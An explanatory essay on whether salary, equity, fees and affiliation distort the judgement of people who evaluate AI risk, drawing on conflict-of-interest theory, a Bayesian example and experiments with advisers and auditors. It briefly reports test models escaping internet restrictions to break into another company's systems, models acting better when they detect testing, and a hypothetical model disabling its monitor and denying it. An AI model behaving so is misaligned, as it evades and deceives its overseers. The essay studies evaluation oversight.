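# Whether pay and affiliation distort the judgement of people who assess AI risk

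## Who assesses AI risk, and what ties them to AI companies

AI risk assessment means judging how much harm an AI system could do and how well its developer guards against that harm. Much of it happens inside the companies that build the systems. Andrew Freedman, head of the nonprofit Fathom, estimated in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that a few dozen organisations worldwide do this work outside those companies. The people who assess the systems, called evaluators, tend to have some tie to the companies they judge, such as a salary, shares, a fee, the hope of being given access again, or a friend on the staff. Since at least 2024, people in and around the field have argued over whether these ties change what evaluators conclude or only what they are willing to write down.

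Many of these assessments concern the alignment problem, the difficulty of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. Developers train modern systems rather than programming their goals directly, and training can produce a system that flatters or deceives its users, or pursues an aim nobody chose, while still scoring well on tests. The possible harm grows with the system's abilities. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley that studies advanced AI, warns that humanity could unintentionally lose control of systems broadly more capable than people.

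A risk evaluation is a test or inspection that informs a decision about an AI system. Researchers typically give the model a series of questions or scenarios and study its responses. Some evaluations measure ability, such as whether the model could help someone hack a company or build a biological weapon. Others look for bad conduct, such as lying or doing things nobody assigned, and others examine the company's safety procedures. In red-teaming, specialists try to persuade or trick a model into bypassing its safeguards, often through role-play or by asking the same thing many times.

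Large developers publish safety frameworks that describe which levels of dangerous ability they look for and what precautions those levels would call for. Evaluators test whether a model reaches any of these levels. If it does, the company can add safeguards, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, or postpone the release, and the evaluators test again. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told NPR that this cycle of tests and fixes helps inform the decision to release.

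An AI company has to decide whether to keep training a model and whether its own staff may use it, as well as whether to release it. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally got around their restrictions on internet access and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, take this as a sign of how much danger can arise before a model is released. An evaluator can warn that a system is too dangerous to build, use or release as planned, but the company normally decides whether to act on the warning.

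Assessing AI risk takes judgement, because test results can be hard to interpret. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit concerned with the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is hard to know whether a result holds outside the test setting. Models also increasingly detect when they are being tested, and may behave better as a result. Evidence can remain ambiguous even after long access to a company's data. METR's staff had about eleven weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and they reported that much of the confidential evidence allowed several plausible readings. Pay and affiliation have more room to influence an assessor's conclusions when results are ambiguous, because the assessor has to decide what they mean.

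### The kinds of evaluator

An internal evaluator works for the company whose systems or practices are being assessed. A prominent example is Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who also oversees its safety framework as responsible scaling officer. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* described him in both roles in November 2026, when Anthropic was preparing a public share offering that could have been the largest ever. Teams below that level run the tests. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic still did much of their testing in-house. A practical reason is that staff who test a model during training can have a weakness fixed before launch.

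An outside evaluator works for an organisation other than the AI company, whoever pays for the evaluation. METR acted as one when it checked part of a risk report that Anthropic had written about itself in August 2026. METR's staff agreed in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but they also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. The same evidence supported both conclusions, and how a reader takes the report depends a good deal on which one the evaluator stresses.

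AI developers have mostly been free to choose whether to bring in an outside evaluator. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks provide for external evaluation "as appropriate", and OpenAI's promises it "when available and feasible". Rules have begun to limit that choice. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to independent external evaluation, and Illinois' SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance.

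Embedded evaluators are outside evaluators who work inside an AI company, with access to its systems, staff and documents. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun to give a METR team access like that of employees. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, the team had six members, with a desk, company equipment and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk staff. OpenAI followed in November with four organisations, on narrower terms.

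Governments employ evaluators too, probably the best known being the British government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. AI companies do not pay its staff, but the staff too need the companies' models to do their work, and an AI company is the obvious next employer for someone with their skills. The categories also overlap. METR reviews Anthropic from outside, has people embedded there, and lists the AI Security Institute as both a partner and a funder.

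### The ties

A person has a conflict of interest when they owe others an impartial judgement and have an interest that tends to interfere with it. Someone with a conflict of interest can still judge well.

Salary is the simplest tie. Evaluators who keep their jobs earn the same salary whether or not the company releases a model. Equity, which is pay in shares or rights to shares, rises and falls in value with the company. It usually vests, which means that employees gain ownership of a promised block of shares in instalments over several years and forfeit the rest if they leave early.

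Suppose an evaluator owns $1 million in vested shares and has another $1 million still to vest. If halting a release lowers the share price by 10%, the halt costs her $200,000. If she also loses her job in the dispute, she loses all of her unvested shares and 10% of the value of her vested ones, a total of $1.1 million. These figures are invented but plausible. One participant in the 2024 debate said, without giving a source, that mid-level engineers and researchers at the large AI companies earn $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in equity.

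Outside evaluators are tied to AI companies by fees. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, generally asks its clients to pay a market rate. Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out pay that depends on the result, and bars staff with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic admits pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also has a separate business relationship with Anthropic, in which it encourages other firms to adopt Anthropic's AI tools.

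Evaluators who refuse all fees still depend on AI companies for access to their models. METR is funded by donations and takes no money from AI companies, but the companies give it access to unreleased models and large amounts of free computing. METR has disclosed that these benefits give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. The companies can also keep access very short. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine the Astra model and got four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard, suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". Even if a company makes no threats, an evaluator who wants to see its next model can work out what might endanger that access.

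Some evaluators have worked for the AI companies they assess, or may do so in future. Bak-Coleman, a sharp critic of the field, points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) that METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic included an evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic. METR disclosed the talks, but the AEF-1 checklist still recorded no employment conflict because its question covers only people who work for both sides at once. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then contributed to a METR report that covered OpenAI. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), Bak-Coleman adds that some donors invest in AI companies and also fund the charities that support evaluators. He makes a good case that these connections are common, but it would take a different kind of evidence to show that any of these people reached a milder verdict than someone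 without such ties would have.

Affiliation covers ties to a company that exist apart from current pay, such as friendship and loyalty, which don't appear in financial records. METR has disclosed that it works from a shared research centre, Constellation, which also hosts some staff of AI companies, and that some people on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with company staff. Such ties are presumably stronger inside a company, where evaluators eat lunch with the people whose work they judge and may well have joined because they believed in the company. It is hard to exclude people with these ties without also losing their knowledge. Robin Bloomfield, who worked on nuclear safety before he worked on AI evaluation for the British government, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths in their careers.

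### How the question arose in 2024

One tie in 2024 was by marriage. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, Karnofsky (2024) announced his move from the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy to a policy institute, and mentioned that his wife was the president of a major AI company. In a comment on 30 April, Adam Scholl, a writer on AI safety, asked whether this worried him. Scholl guessed that Karnofsky might be among the ten people who would lose the most money if the world paused AI development. Karnofsky replied two weeks later that his wife did not currently plan to divest all of her equity.

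In September, Scholl generalized the point in a short post titled *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity*. He recalled that early writers on AI risk had debated elaborate safety schemes, such as confining an AI to answering questions from inside a sealed box, and he saw a far more basic failure in how AI companies pay people. Nearly all their staff, including those who decide whether a new model is safe to build and release, receive a large part of their pay in equity, which would probably lose value if the company stopped building and releasing models. Nearly everyone responsible for warning of danger therefore stands to lose a lot of money by doing so. He proposed paying those people in cash.

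The most searching reply apparently came from Ryan Greenblatt. He described himself in 2025 as chief scientist at Redwood Research, and METR now lists him among its technical staff. He has since done the job in question, as one of three researchers who went into OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

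The man who wrote the reply had already put a similar proposal to various people, and he sided with Scholl. The best objection he knew was that colleagues may take an alarm more seriously when it comes from one of their own who loses money by raising it. The strength of that objection depends on facts that neither man claimed to know. One is how much the conflict of interest, and what he called a "tribal-ish" affiliation with the company, alter evaluators' judgement. Another is how much of the trouble comes from evaluators who fail to raise the alarm, and how much from a company, or a world, that fails to respect it. He added that he would think the case for ordinary equity pay was pretty good if he could be confident that every evaluator was incorruptible and wholly altruistic.

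The exchange left three questions open. The first is whether pay and affiliation distort the judgement of people who assess AI risk. The second is whether anyone could reasonably assume that these people are incorruptible, so their ties would not matter. The third is whether the failure in AI safety lies in a machine that does not do what people intend, an assessor who misses or plays down the danger, or a company that carries on despite being warned.

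## What it means for an evaluator's judgement to be distorted

Most thinking about conflicts of interest comes from law, medicine and professional ethics. In *Commentary on "Boundary Between Professional Engineering Society and State Licensing Board"*, the philosopher Michael Davis includes special connections and commitments among the interests that can create a conflict, but only when the person is supposed to exercise judgement on someone else's behalf. A salesman who praises his company's AI model has an interest in selling it but no conflict of interest, because nobody relies on him for impartial judgement.

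It is less obvious whom an internal evaluator judges for. Her shares create a conflict because the model could also harm people outside the company, who rely on her judgement too. If she owed her judgement only to her employer, the shares might even help, since they give her a reason to care how the company does. Rodwin explains in *Conflicts of Interest in Medicine* (2018) that the law recognises conflicts with a person's own gain and conflicts between loyalties. A doctor who sells the drugs she prescribes has a financial conflict, while one who enrols her own patient in a drug trial has divided loyalties, because the trial exists to produce knowledge and may not give the patient the best treatment. An internal evaluator with shares has both kinds of conflict.

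Medical writers mostly use political philosopher Dennis Thompson's definition of a conflict of interest. His 1993 article *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* separates a professional's primary interest, such as a patient's welfare or the validity of research, from secondary interests such as money. It defines a conflict as a set of conditions in which a secondary interest tends to influence professional judgement more than it should. The US Institute of Medicine adapted this wording in a 2009 report, with Thompson on the committee. The report's second chapter, *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, defines a conflict as circumstances that create a risk of undue influence on professional "judgment or actions". Including actions is useful for AI evaluation because someone can judge a model correctly and still write a misleading report about it.

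Scholars still disagree about how to define a conflict of interest. Schwab (2019), in *Defining Conflicts of Interest in Terms of Judgment*, calls a clear definition elusive, whereas Rodwin thinks the law has long had one and that Thompson muddied it. Rodwin complains, among other things, that it is hard to tell when an influence has become "undue". That difficulty matters a lot to a regulator deciding which ties to ban, but less here, because Thompson and Rodwin agree that a conflict of interest is a feature of someone's situation.

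A person can have a conflict of interest without having done anything wrong. Thompson (2009), in *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine*, describes a conflict as a tendency, which exists whether or not the interest sways anyone in a particular case. If the interest does sway a professional's judgement, the case becomes something else, such as negligence, scientific misconduct or bribery. A conflict doesn't imply a mistake either. An evaluator with a million dollars in shares in a model's developer may correctly call the model safe after careful work. Rules against conflicts still apply to that evaluator, just as the rule against driving after several drinks applies to drivers who would have got home without an accident.

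Some conflicts of interest are much worse than others. According to the National Academies, undue influence is more likely when the secondary interest is large compared with normal income in the profession, when the relationship is long or close, and when the person has a lot of discretion. The possible harm grows with the importance of the primary interest and the number of people affected, and shrinks if independent colleagues review the decision. By these criteria, an internal evaluator with two-thirds of her pay in equity has a severe conflict. An engineer who only runs scripted tests has a milder one, because she has less discretion.

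### Four ways a tie can lead to a wrong assessment

Suppose a company wants to release a model that is in fact dangerous. In 3 of 200 test runs, the model switched off the software that monitors it and then denied doing so. The company's engineers suspect a fault in the test. Four evaluators assess the model, and all declare it safe.

Ruth owns shares in the company. She looks at the three runs, finds the engineers' explanation convincing and moves on. Without the shares, she would have found it weak and asked them to repeat the runs. Her belief is distorted, meaning that she sincerely holds it but would not hold it without her tie to the company. The Online Ethics Center's *Conflicts of Interest* warns that such bias can threaten research more seriously than deliberate misconduct, because the biased person doesn't know about it. It can also affect a researcher's choice of what to test. Ruth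 might have chosen tests that were unlikely to find anything.

Imran works for an outside firm that hopes to get more work from the company. He thinks the three runs show a real danger, but his report calls them isolated anomalies and concludes that the model is fit for release. He has softened his report, though his judgement isn't distorted. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues point out in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) that if companies can shop around for evaluators, evaluators have a reason to be lenient, because leniency wins repeat business. That incentive could lead to either Ruth's mistake or Imran's softening, and their reports might read exactly alike.

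Petra has believed since graduate school that odd behaviour in tests almost never carries over to real use. She owns no shares and she says what she thinks. The company hired her over two candidates who were more worried, and her predecessor resigned after losing an argument about an earlier model. Petra's pay has not changed her opinion, which helped her get the job. This is selection, and it can happen without anyone planning it, since worried people may leave. Selection can also affect whole organisations. Kalkar and colleagues recount that before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that failed to get a top rating for its securities from one agency could go to another. Even if no agency had changed its mind for money, investors would have ended up seeing the most lenient agency's rating.

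Joel never heard about the three runs because the company removed them from his data as faulty. It gave him a week to finish, and "safe" was a reasonable conclusion from the data that remained. Kalkar and colleagues report that companies largely control what evaluators assess and how much of it the public learns. To stop companies from getting a better result by withholding information, Kalkar and colleagues want "insufficient evidence" to count as a finding. Joel could then have reported insufficient evidence, but only if he had suspected that something was missing. If he had received all the data and left the awkward files unopened out of friendship for the engineers, his belief would have been distorted, like Ruth's.

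The four cases call for different remedies. Paying Ruth in cash, as Scholl proposed in 2024, would correct her verdict but wouldn't change the other three. An anonymous questionnaire would reveal Imran's honest view, but the others would repeat what they had already written. Joel needs the missing runs. Petra's job could be given to someone else, or she could be joined by a colleague who disagrees with her, but little else would help.

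Only Ruth's judgement has been distorted in the strict sense. This makes evidence about real evaluators hard to interpret. If evaluators paid by AI companies raised fewer alarms than unpaid ones, the payment might have changed their minds, or the companies might have hired many people like Petra. Telling these explanations apart requires an experiment, such as one that assigns payments at random and also asks people for their private opinions.

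### What a listener should infer

Someone who hears an evaluator call a model safe usually can't tell whether the evaluator resembles Ruth, Imran, Petra or Joel. But all four kinds of distortion have the same outward effect, which is fewer alarms about dangerous models than there should be. A listener who can estimate how many fewer can use Bayes' rule to work out how far to trust the evaluator. Bayes' rule is a formula for revising the probability of a claim after new evidence, based on how much more likely that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

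Take some invented numbers. Before anyone speaks, the chance that a model is unsafe is 20%. An impartial evaluator raises the alarm over 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. A tied evaluator raises it over 50% of unsafe models and 5% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, 200 are unsafe and 800 are safe, which gives these results:

| | Impartial evaluator | Tied evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms over unsafe models | 180 | 100 |
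| Alarms over safe models | 80 | 40 |
| **Chance of danger after an alarm** | 180 of 260, about 69% | 100 of 140, about 71% |
| Silence over unsafe models | 20 | 100 |
| Silence over safe models | 720 | 760 |
| **Chance of danger after silence** | 20 of 740, about 3% | 100 of 860, about 12% |

A flagged model is about equally likely to be unsafe whichever evaluator flags it, but a model that passes is four times as likely to be unsafe if the evaluator has a tie. The tie therefore reduces the reliability of a pass far more than that of a warning. The tied evaluator also fails to warn about many unsafe models, passing 100 of them while the impartial evaluator passes 20.

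The reason is easiest to see in odds. Before the evaluator reports, the odds of danger are 1 to 4. An alarm multiplies them by the alarm rate for unsafe models divided by the alarm rate for safe ones, which is 90/10 = 9 for the impartial evaluator and 50/5 = 10 for the tied one. The tie lowers both alarm rates by about the same proportion, so their ratio barely changes. Silence from the impartial evaluator multiplies the odds by 10/90, which cuts them to a ninth, while silence from the tied evaluator multiplies them by 50/95, which only about halves them. An evaluator who never raised an alarm would give the listener no information, and the chance of danger would stay at 20%.

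The result for alarms depends on how much the tie suppresses true alarms and how much it suppresses false ones. Suppose it suppresses only true alarms, so the tied evaluator raises the alarm over 50% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. The chance of danger after an alarm then falls to about 56%. This could happen if an evaluator sometimes raised a weak alarm to prove her independence. Thompson mentions a similar suspicion about professors with industry ties: when they criticise industry, people may discount the criticism as overcompensation. If the tie mainly deters false alarms, an alarm becomes more convincing than an impartial evaluator's, which is the idea behind paying evaluators in shares. The result for silence depends less on these rates, because an evaluator who misses half of all unsafe models can't offer much reassurance, however she treats the safe ones.

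A listener who doesn't know about the tie will put the danger at 3% when it is 12%. That is a good reason to disclose ties, but disclosure helps only if the listener corrects for them. Thompson warns that patients sometimes trust a doctor more after hearing about a conflict of interest, when they should be warier.

Agreement among several tied evaluators, as in the example with Ruth and the others, may add little evidence of safety, because errors that come from a shared tie are unlikely to be independent. If four evaluators each had the tied evaluator's alarm rates and made their errors independently, four silences would lower the chance of danger to about 2%, slightly lower than after one silence from an impartial evaluator. But if the company had removed the same three runs from everyone's data, the four might always give the same result, and the chance of danger after their silence would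 stay at 12% however many of them signed.

### When an affiliation counts against a claim

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of accepting or rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from, as in "She owns shares in the company, so her argument is wrong." People discussing conflicts of interest can easily commit this fallacy or unfairly accuse someone else of it.

Suppose Ruth writes that the three strange runs came from a bug, and that a particular line of the test script accidentally shuts down the monitoring software. Anyone with the script can check this, and once somebody competent has done so, Ruth's shares are irrelevant to whether she was right. But suppose she writes that she has studied the company's confidential records and found nothing to worry about. The reader has only her word for this. How far to trust it depends on how often people in her position would say the same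 about a dangerous model, and her shares are relevant to that.

People with conflicts of interest often ask to be judged on their decisions, not their finances. The National Academies reply that most people affected by a professional's decision cannot judge it, and that the experts who can may find out only after the damage is done. Many decisions are also close calls, with plausible reasons on each side. These points apply fairly strongly to AI evaluation. Readers of METR's October 2026 assessment of Anthropic could follow the reasoning but could not see the internal data behind it.

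Most evaluation reports mix arguments with testimony. A reader may be able to check every step of an argument and still have to trust the evaluator about what she left out. For example, Ruth's bug might explain only two of the three runs, and she might not have mentioned that the third used a different script. Her shares are a good reason to ask about the third run, but they don't show that she hid anything.

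The opposite error is to treat reassurance from a tied evaluator as a sign of danger. In the numerical example, the tied evaluator's silence still lowers the chance of danger from 20% to 12%, so it is weak evidence of safety. Silence would be evidence of danger only if tied evaluators kept quiet more often about unsafe models than about safe ones. That could happen if a company pressured its evaluators only when it had something to hide, but a listener would need evidence of this beyond the tie itself.

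### Evaluators who gain from finding danger

Some evaluators instead have an interest in finding problems. A nonprofit whose donors fear an AI catastrophe may find it easier to raise money after an alarming result. A researcher who made her name by warning about AI would lose some standing if the danger turned out to be small. A firm that sells repairs as well as evaluations earns more when it finds something to repair. Kalkar and colleagues would forbid evaluators to sell such services to the companies they evaluate.

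Funding that depends on finding danger creates a conflict of interest on any of the definitions above. Whether belief can create one is more contentious. Rodwin describes a series of medical writers who want to count intellectual commitments as conflicts too, including David Horrobin, who thought fanaticism about a single issue was far more serious than a financial interest. Rodwin objects that counting them would make every possible source of bias a conflict of interest, and the term would stop being useful. He seems right. Neither a researcher's conviction that AI is dangerous nor Petra's conviction that it isn't is a conflict of interest, though Petra has one if her salary depends on keeping that conviction.

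A listener needs to know how often an evaluator raises the alarm over safe models. Suppose an evaluator's errors mirror those of the tied evaluator above, so that she raises the alarm over 95% of unsafe models and 50% of safe ones. Out of the same 1,000 models she raises 590 alarms, of which 190 are correct. The chance that a model is dangerous after she raises the alarm is therefore about 32%, compared with 69% for the impartial evaluator. When she raises no alarm, the chance is about 2%, roughly as low as with the impartial evaluator. Whichever way an evaluator's interest runs, it weakens the statements that serve it much more than those that go against it.

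The four kinds of distortion also apply, with small changes, to an evaluator who needs AI to be dangerous. She may come to believe that it is, or may report more danger than she believes there is. Selection also plays a part, because people who worry about AI are presumably more likely to take up this work than people who don't. Restricted evidence is less of a problem here, because the companies control most of the evidence and have little reason to hide signs that their systems are safe.

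An evaluator can also have an interest both in overstating risk and in understating it. Some of METR's donors may be worried about AI, for example, while its access to models depends on the companies' goodwill. These pressures may not cancel out, because they may affect different statements. Such an evaluator could be tempted to sound alarmed about AI in general but mild about the particular company that has just given it access. Kalkar and colleagues cite a related concern, that evaluators and company staff often hold similar views about AI risk, which could lead both groups to exaggerate one danger and overlook another.

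Kalkar and colleagues have an interest of their own. All four belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, and they want the law to make AI companies pay for independent evaluation without letting them choose the evaluator. Their field would presumably grow if this happened. That interest doesn't refute the proposal, which rests largely on comparisons with financial auditing and drug approval that any reader can look up. The interest would matter more if they had asked readers to take their word for how many dangers current evaluators miss.

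## Evidence that payment changes what assessors conclude

To find out whether payment changes what assessors believe, a researcher has to distinguish assessors who believe their verdicts from those who don't. Laboratory experimenters can do this by asking for a second, confidential opinion, or by controlling when people learn about the money. Experiments on working auditors rarely measure what the auditors privately believe, but they involve real fees and auditors who could lose their licences.

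### Paying people for a private estimate

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, recruited 112 people, mostly in their twenties, to act out the sale of a company called E-Settle. Each group of four had a buyer, a seller and an adviser for each, and all four read the same packet of information. The buyer and the seller each wrote down what they thought the company was worth, and their advisers endorsed the figure or suggested changes. The buyer and seller then negotiated, and the experimenters paid them according to how good a price they got.

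The experimenters also asked the advisers to report, in confidence, their true and impartial opinion of the company's value. Eight professors of accounting and finance had valued it at $14 million, and advisers earned an extra $3 if their private estimate came within $3 million of that. An adviser like Imran should give a partisan figure in public and an honest one in private to earn the bonus, while an adviser like Ruth would give a partisan figure both times because she believes it.

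Most of the advisers apparently behaved like Ruth. In the reports that their clients saw, sellers' advisers said a buyer should consider paying up to $20 million, while buyers' advisers said $12.6 million. In private, sellers' advisers valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. The two sides were more than $7 million apart in the reports and just as far apart in private, despite the reward for accuracy.

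This is good evidence that taking a side can distort belief, but it doesn't show that money caused the distortion. To test that, Moore and colleagues paid the advisers in three ways. Some got a flat $9. Some got $3 plus a commission of 50 cents for every million dollars by which the price moved in their client's favour. The rest got $3 plus whatever the client chose to give them afterwards, up to $10, which imitated the hope of future business. The experimenters expected a bigger financial interest to produce a bigger bias, but found no significant difference between the private estimates of the three groups. Advisers favoured their client even on the flat fee, when they gained nothing by it.

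The experiment was too small to rule out an effect of payment on belief. It had 56 advisers spread over six combinations of side and payment, or about nine in each. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads gives a margin of error of about $8 million for how much wider the gap between the two sides was under commission than under a flat fee, which is as large as the gap itself. Even if commissions had increased the bias by half, an experiment of this size would probably have missed it.

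Payment may have had some effect on what the advisers told their clients. Only 17% of those hoping for future business endorsed their client's figure outright, compared with about half of the others, and most of the changes they suggested made the price more extreme. Moore and colleagues take this as a sign that money influences public reports more than private beliefs, but the evidence is thin. Moore and colleagues call the difference statistically significant, but one of the figures they give for it (a chi-squared value of 4.89 with two degrees of freedom) means that chance alone would produce a difference this large about 9% of the time, above the usual 5% threshold. The prices that advisers recommended also did not differ significantly by type of payment.

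Another possible explanation for the private estimates is that the advisers wanted to look consistent. They had already put a partisan figure in writing, and the experimenters would read both reports. Three dollars gave them little reason to admit that they had just misled their clients. Moore and colleagues accept that this could explain their results, but reply that working professionals have even more reason to stay consistent with what they've said. They also cite older research in which people brought their beliefs into line with their public behaviour. If that happened here, the advisers' beliefs did become distorted, but only after they had written their partisan reports.

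The advisers had also seen their client's estimate before making their own, so they might have stayed close to the first number they read. Their private estimates followed their clients' figures fairly closely, with a correlation of 0.63. But the gap between the two sides remained after the experimenters allowed for this. The gap appeared again in another experiment with 112 new people, in which every adviser got a flat fee.

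Moore and colleagues guess that money made so little difference because people who are paid to argue a case have an obvious excuse for doing so, and therefore don't need to persuade themselves that it is true. People who argue out of loyalty lack that excuse. If this is right, a fee is more likely to lead to Imran's mistake, and friendship is more likely to lead to Ruth's. But the researchers thought of this explanation after a result they had not predicted, and their experiment was too small to support it.

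### Professional auditors

The people who valued E-Settle were amateurs, and professionals might be better at resisting bias. The same paper includes an experiment with 139 auditors from one of the four largest American accounting firms, who had been auditing for five years on average. Nine later asked the researchers to leave out their answers. Each auditor read five invented cases. In one, a sporting-goods chain sold one-year, three-year and lifetime memberships and counted all the fees as income for the current year. Half the auditors read that the company in each case had hired them, and the other half read that they were working for an outside investor who was thinking of putting money into it.

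Auditors who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for the investor. That is a difference of less than half a case out of five, and chance alone would produce one this large about 4% of the time. The auditors also gave their own view of the correct accounting, which is closer to a measure of belief. Those who imagined working for the company again favoured it more, but Moore and colleagues report that this difference was not statistically significant, since chance alone would produce one this large 8% of the time. The test statistic they print beside that figure implies slightly under 5%, so one of the two numbers is presumably a misprint.

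This experiment is limited evidence about payment because nobody paid the auditors for reaching either answer. They read a line of text naming their client and faced no consequences for displeasing that client. There was also no neutral group, so unusual strictness among the investor's auditors may explain some of the difference. The auditors gave each answer only once, with no separate confidential report, so we can't tell whether their beliefs were distorted or they softened their reports.

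On the other hand, these auditors had more reason than most to be careful. They had all recently left Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and several worried that this would reflect badly on them. They had also just signed a consent form headed "Auditor independence and bias". An effect that appears under these conditions may be larger in ordinary work, where auditors have real clients they want to keep.

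Auditors usually decide whether a figure proposed by the client is acceptable, rather than working out their own. Evaluators who review a company's own risk report, as METR did for Anthropic in August 2026, are in a similar position. Moore and colleagues suspected that people are less objective when they only have to go along with someone else's judgement, so they asked half the auditors in their study to work out their own answer before judging the client's. Whether they did this first made no significant difference.

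### Learning about the money before or after

Money had a clearer effect in the experiments reported in *Bribing the Self* (Gneezy, Saccardo and colleagues, 2020). Advisers recommended one of two investments to a client and received a commission that depended on which one they recommended. Those who learned about the commission before evaluating the investments were more likely to give biased advice than those who learned about it afterwards.

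All the advisers knew about the commission by the time they made a recommendation, but when they learned about it still affected their advice. Advisers who didn't care about the client would have recommended whatever paid best, regardless of when they found out. So at least some of the biased advisers must have been influenced by what they were thinking about while they studied the investments.

Suppose Ruth had read about the three strange test runs before she owned any shares, and had decided that they looked bad. If somebody gave her $1 million in shares an hour later, she could still write that the model is safe, but she would have to contradict an opinion she remembered holding. The Ruth who owned shares all along found the engineers' explanation convincing the first time she heard it, so she had no earlier opinion to contradict and could go on thinking of herself as honest. Gneezy and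 colleagues call this self-deception, and found that advisers' capacity for it is limited.

Timing is still indirect evidence about belief. An adviser who already knows which investment pays a commission might just stop looking at the other one, rather than talk herself into thinking the first is better. She would then have no real opinion to distort, much like an evaluator who doesn't open files that might contain unwelcome findings. In practice the difference may not matter much, since the client gets bad advice either way and the adviser can say she never knowingly lied.

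The results of the two laboratory studies conflict less than they appear to. In the E-Settle sale, every adviser had a client to please, and that alone moved estimates by millions of dollars, so any further effect of a commission would have been hard to detect. In the investment experiments, the commission itself gave the adviser a reason to prefer one answer. An evaluator who owns shares in the company they assess has both a company to please and a direct interest in the answer.

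An internal evaluator is also in the worse of the two positions that Gneezy and colleagues compared, because she usually learns about her equity when she takes the job, perhaps years before she sees the model. Reversing that order would be hard for employees but might be possible for outside evaluators, who could read test results and write down a verdict before learning which company's model had produced the results.

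### Why ambiguous evidence makes it worse

Self-serving bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to read ambiguous evidence to suit one's own interests without noticing. The usual explanation is that people easily think of arguments for the position they have taken or the result they want, and have to work harder to think of arguments against it. When they later try to be impartial, they still have more arguments ready for that side. An adviser who has spent twenty minutes explaining why E-Settle is worth a lot will easily recall those reasons when she writes the confidential report.

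This can only happen if the evidence leaves room for more than one conclusion. If the packet on E-Settle had included a binding offer of exactly $14 million from a reliable buyer, hardly anyone could have sincerely arrived at $17.6 million. The sellers' advisers could because valuing a young company means guessing at its future. Moore and colleagues likewise picked accounting problems to which the rules gave no clear answer. That was a sensible way to look for bias, but their experiments therefore don't show how quickly the bias shrinks as the evidence becomes firmer.

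Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, argue that professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. The threat of punishment deters someone who is thinking about lying, but not someone who believes what she is saying. If most bad assessments come from people who believe them, fines and codes of conduct will do little, and the remedy has to be removing the interest or bringing in someone who doesn't share it. Incentives should work much better against deliberate misreporting. An experiment in India tested this on assessors who were judging something far less ambiguous than the value of a company.

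### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its heavily polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. The plant chooses and pays the auditor. Auditors visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure pollutants in the air and water, and send their report to the plant and the state regulator.

Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports. These rules were meant to keep them honest, but Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that the regulators, auditors and plants all agreed the system produced unreliable information. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the area, cost roughly 40,000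 rupees (about $800). Plants reported paying about 24,000 on average, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to change the system for some plants and not for others. Their sample was 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, and they put about half of them, chosen at random, under new rules for the 2009 and 2010 audits. The experiment changed four things:

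- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- The auditor's fee came from a central pool. It was a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to check a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They measured the same pollutants in the same places, typically about ten days after the auditor.
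- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the same colleges made identical visits to plants under the old rules. Auditors there had no warning of the visits, and their pay did not depend on them. The researchers could therefore compare auditors' reports with what was coming out of the chimneys and pipes under both systems.

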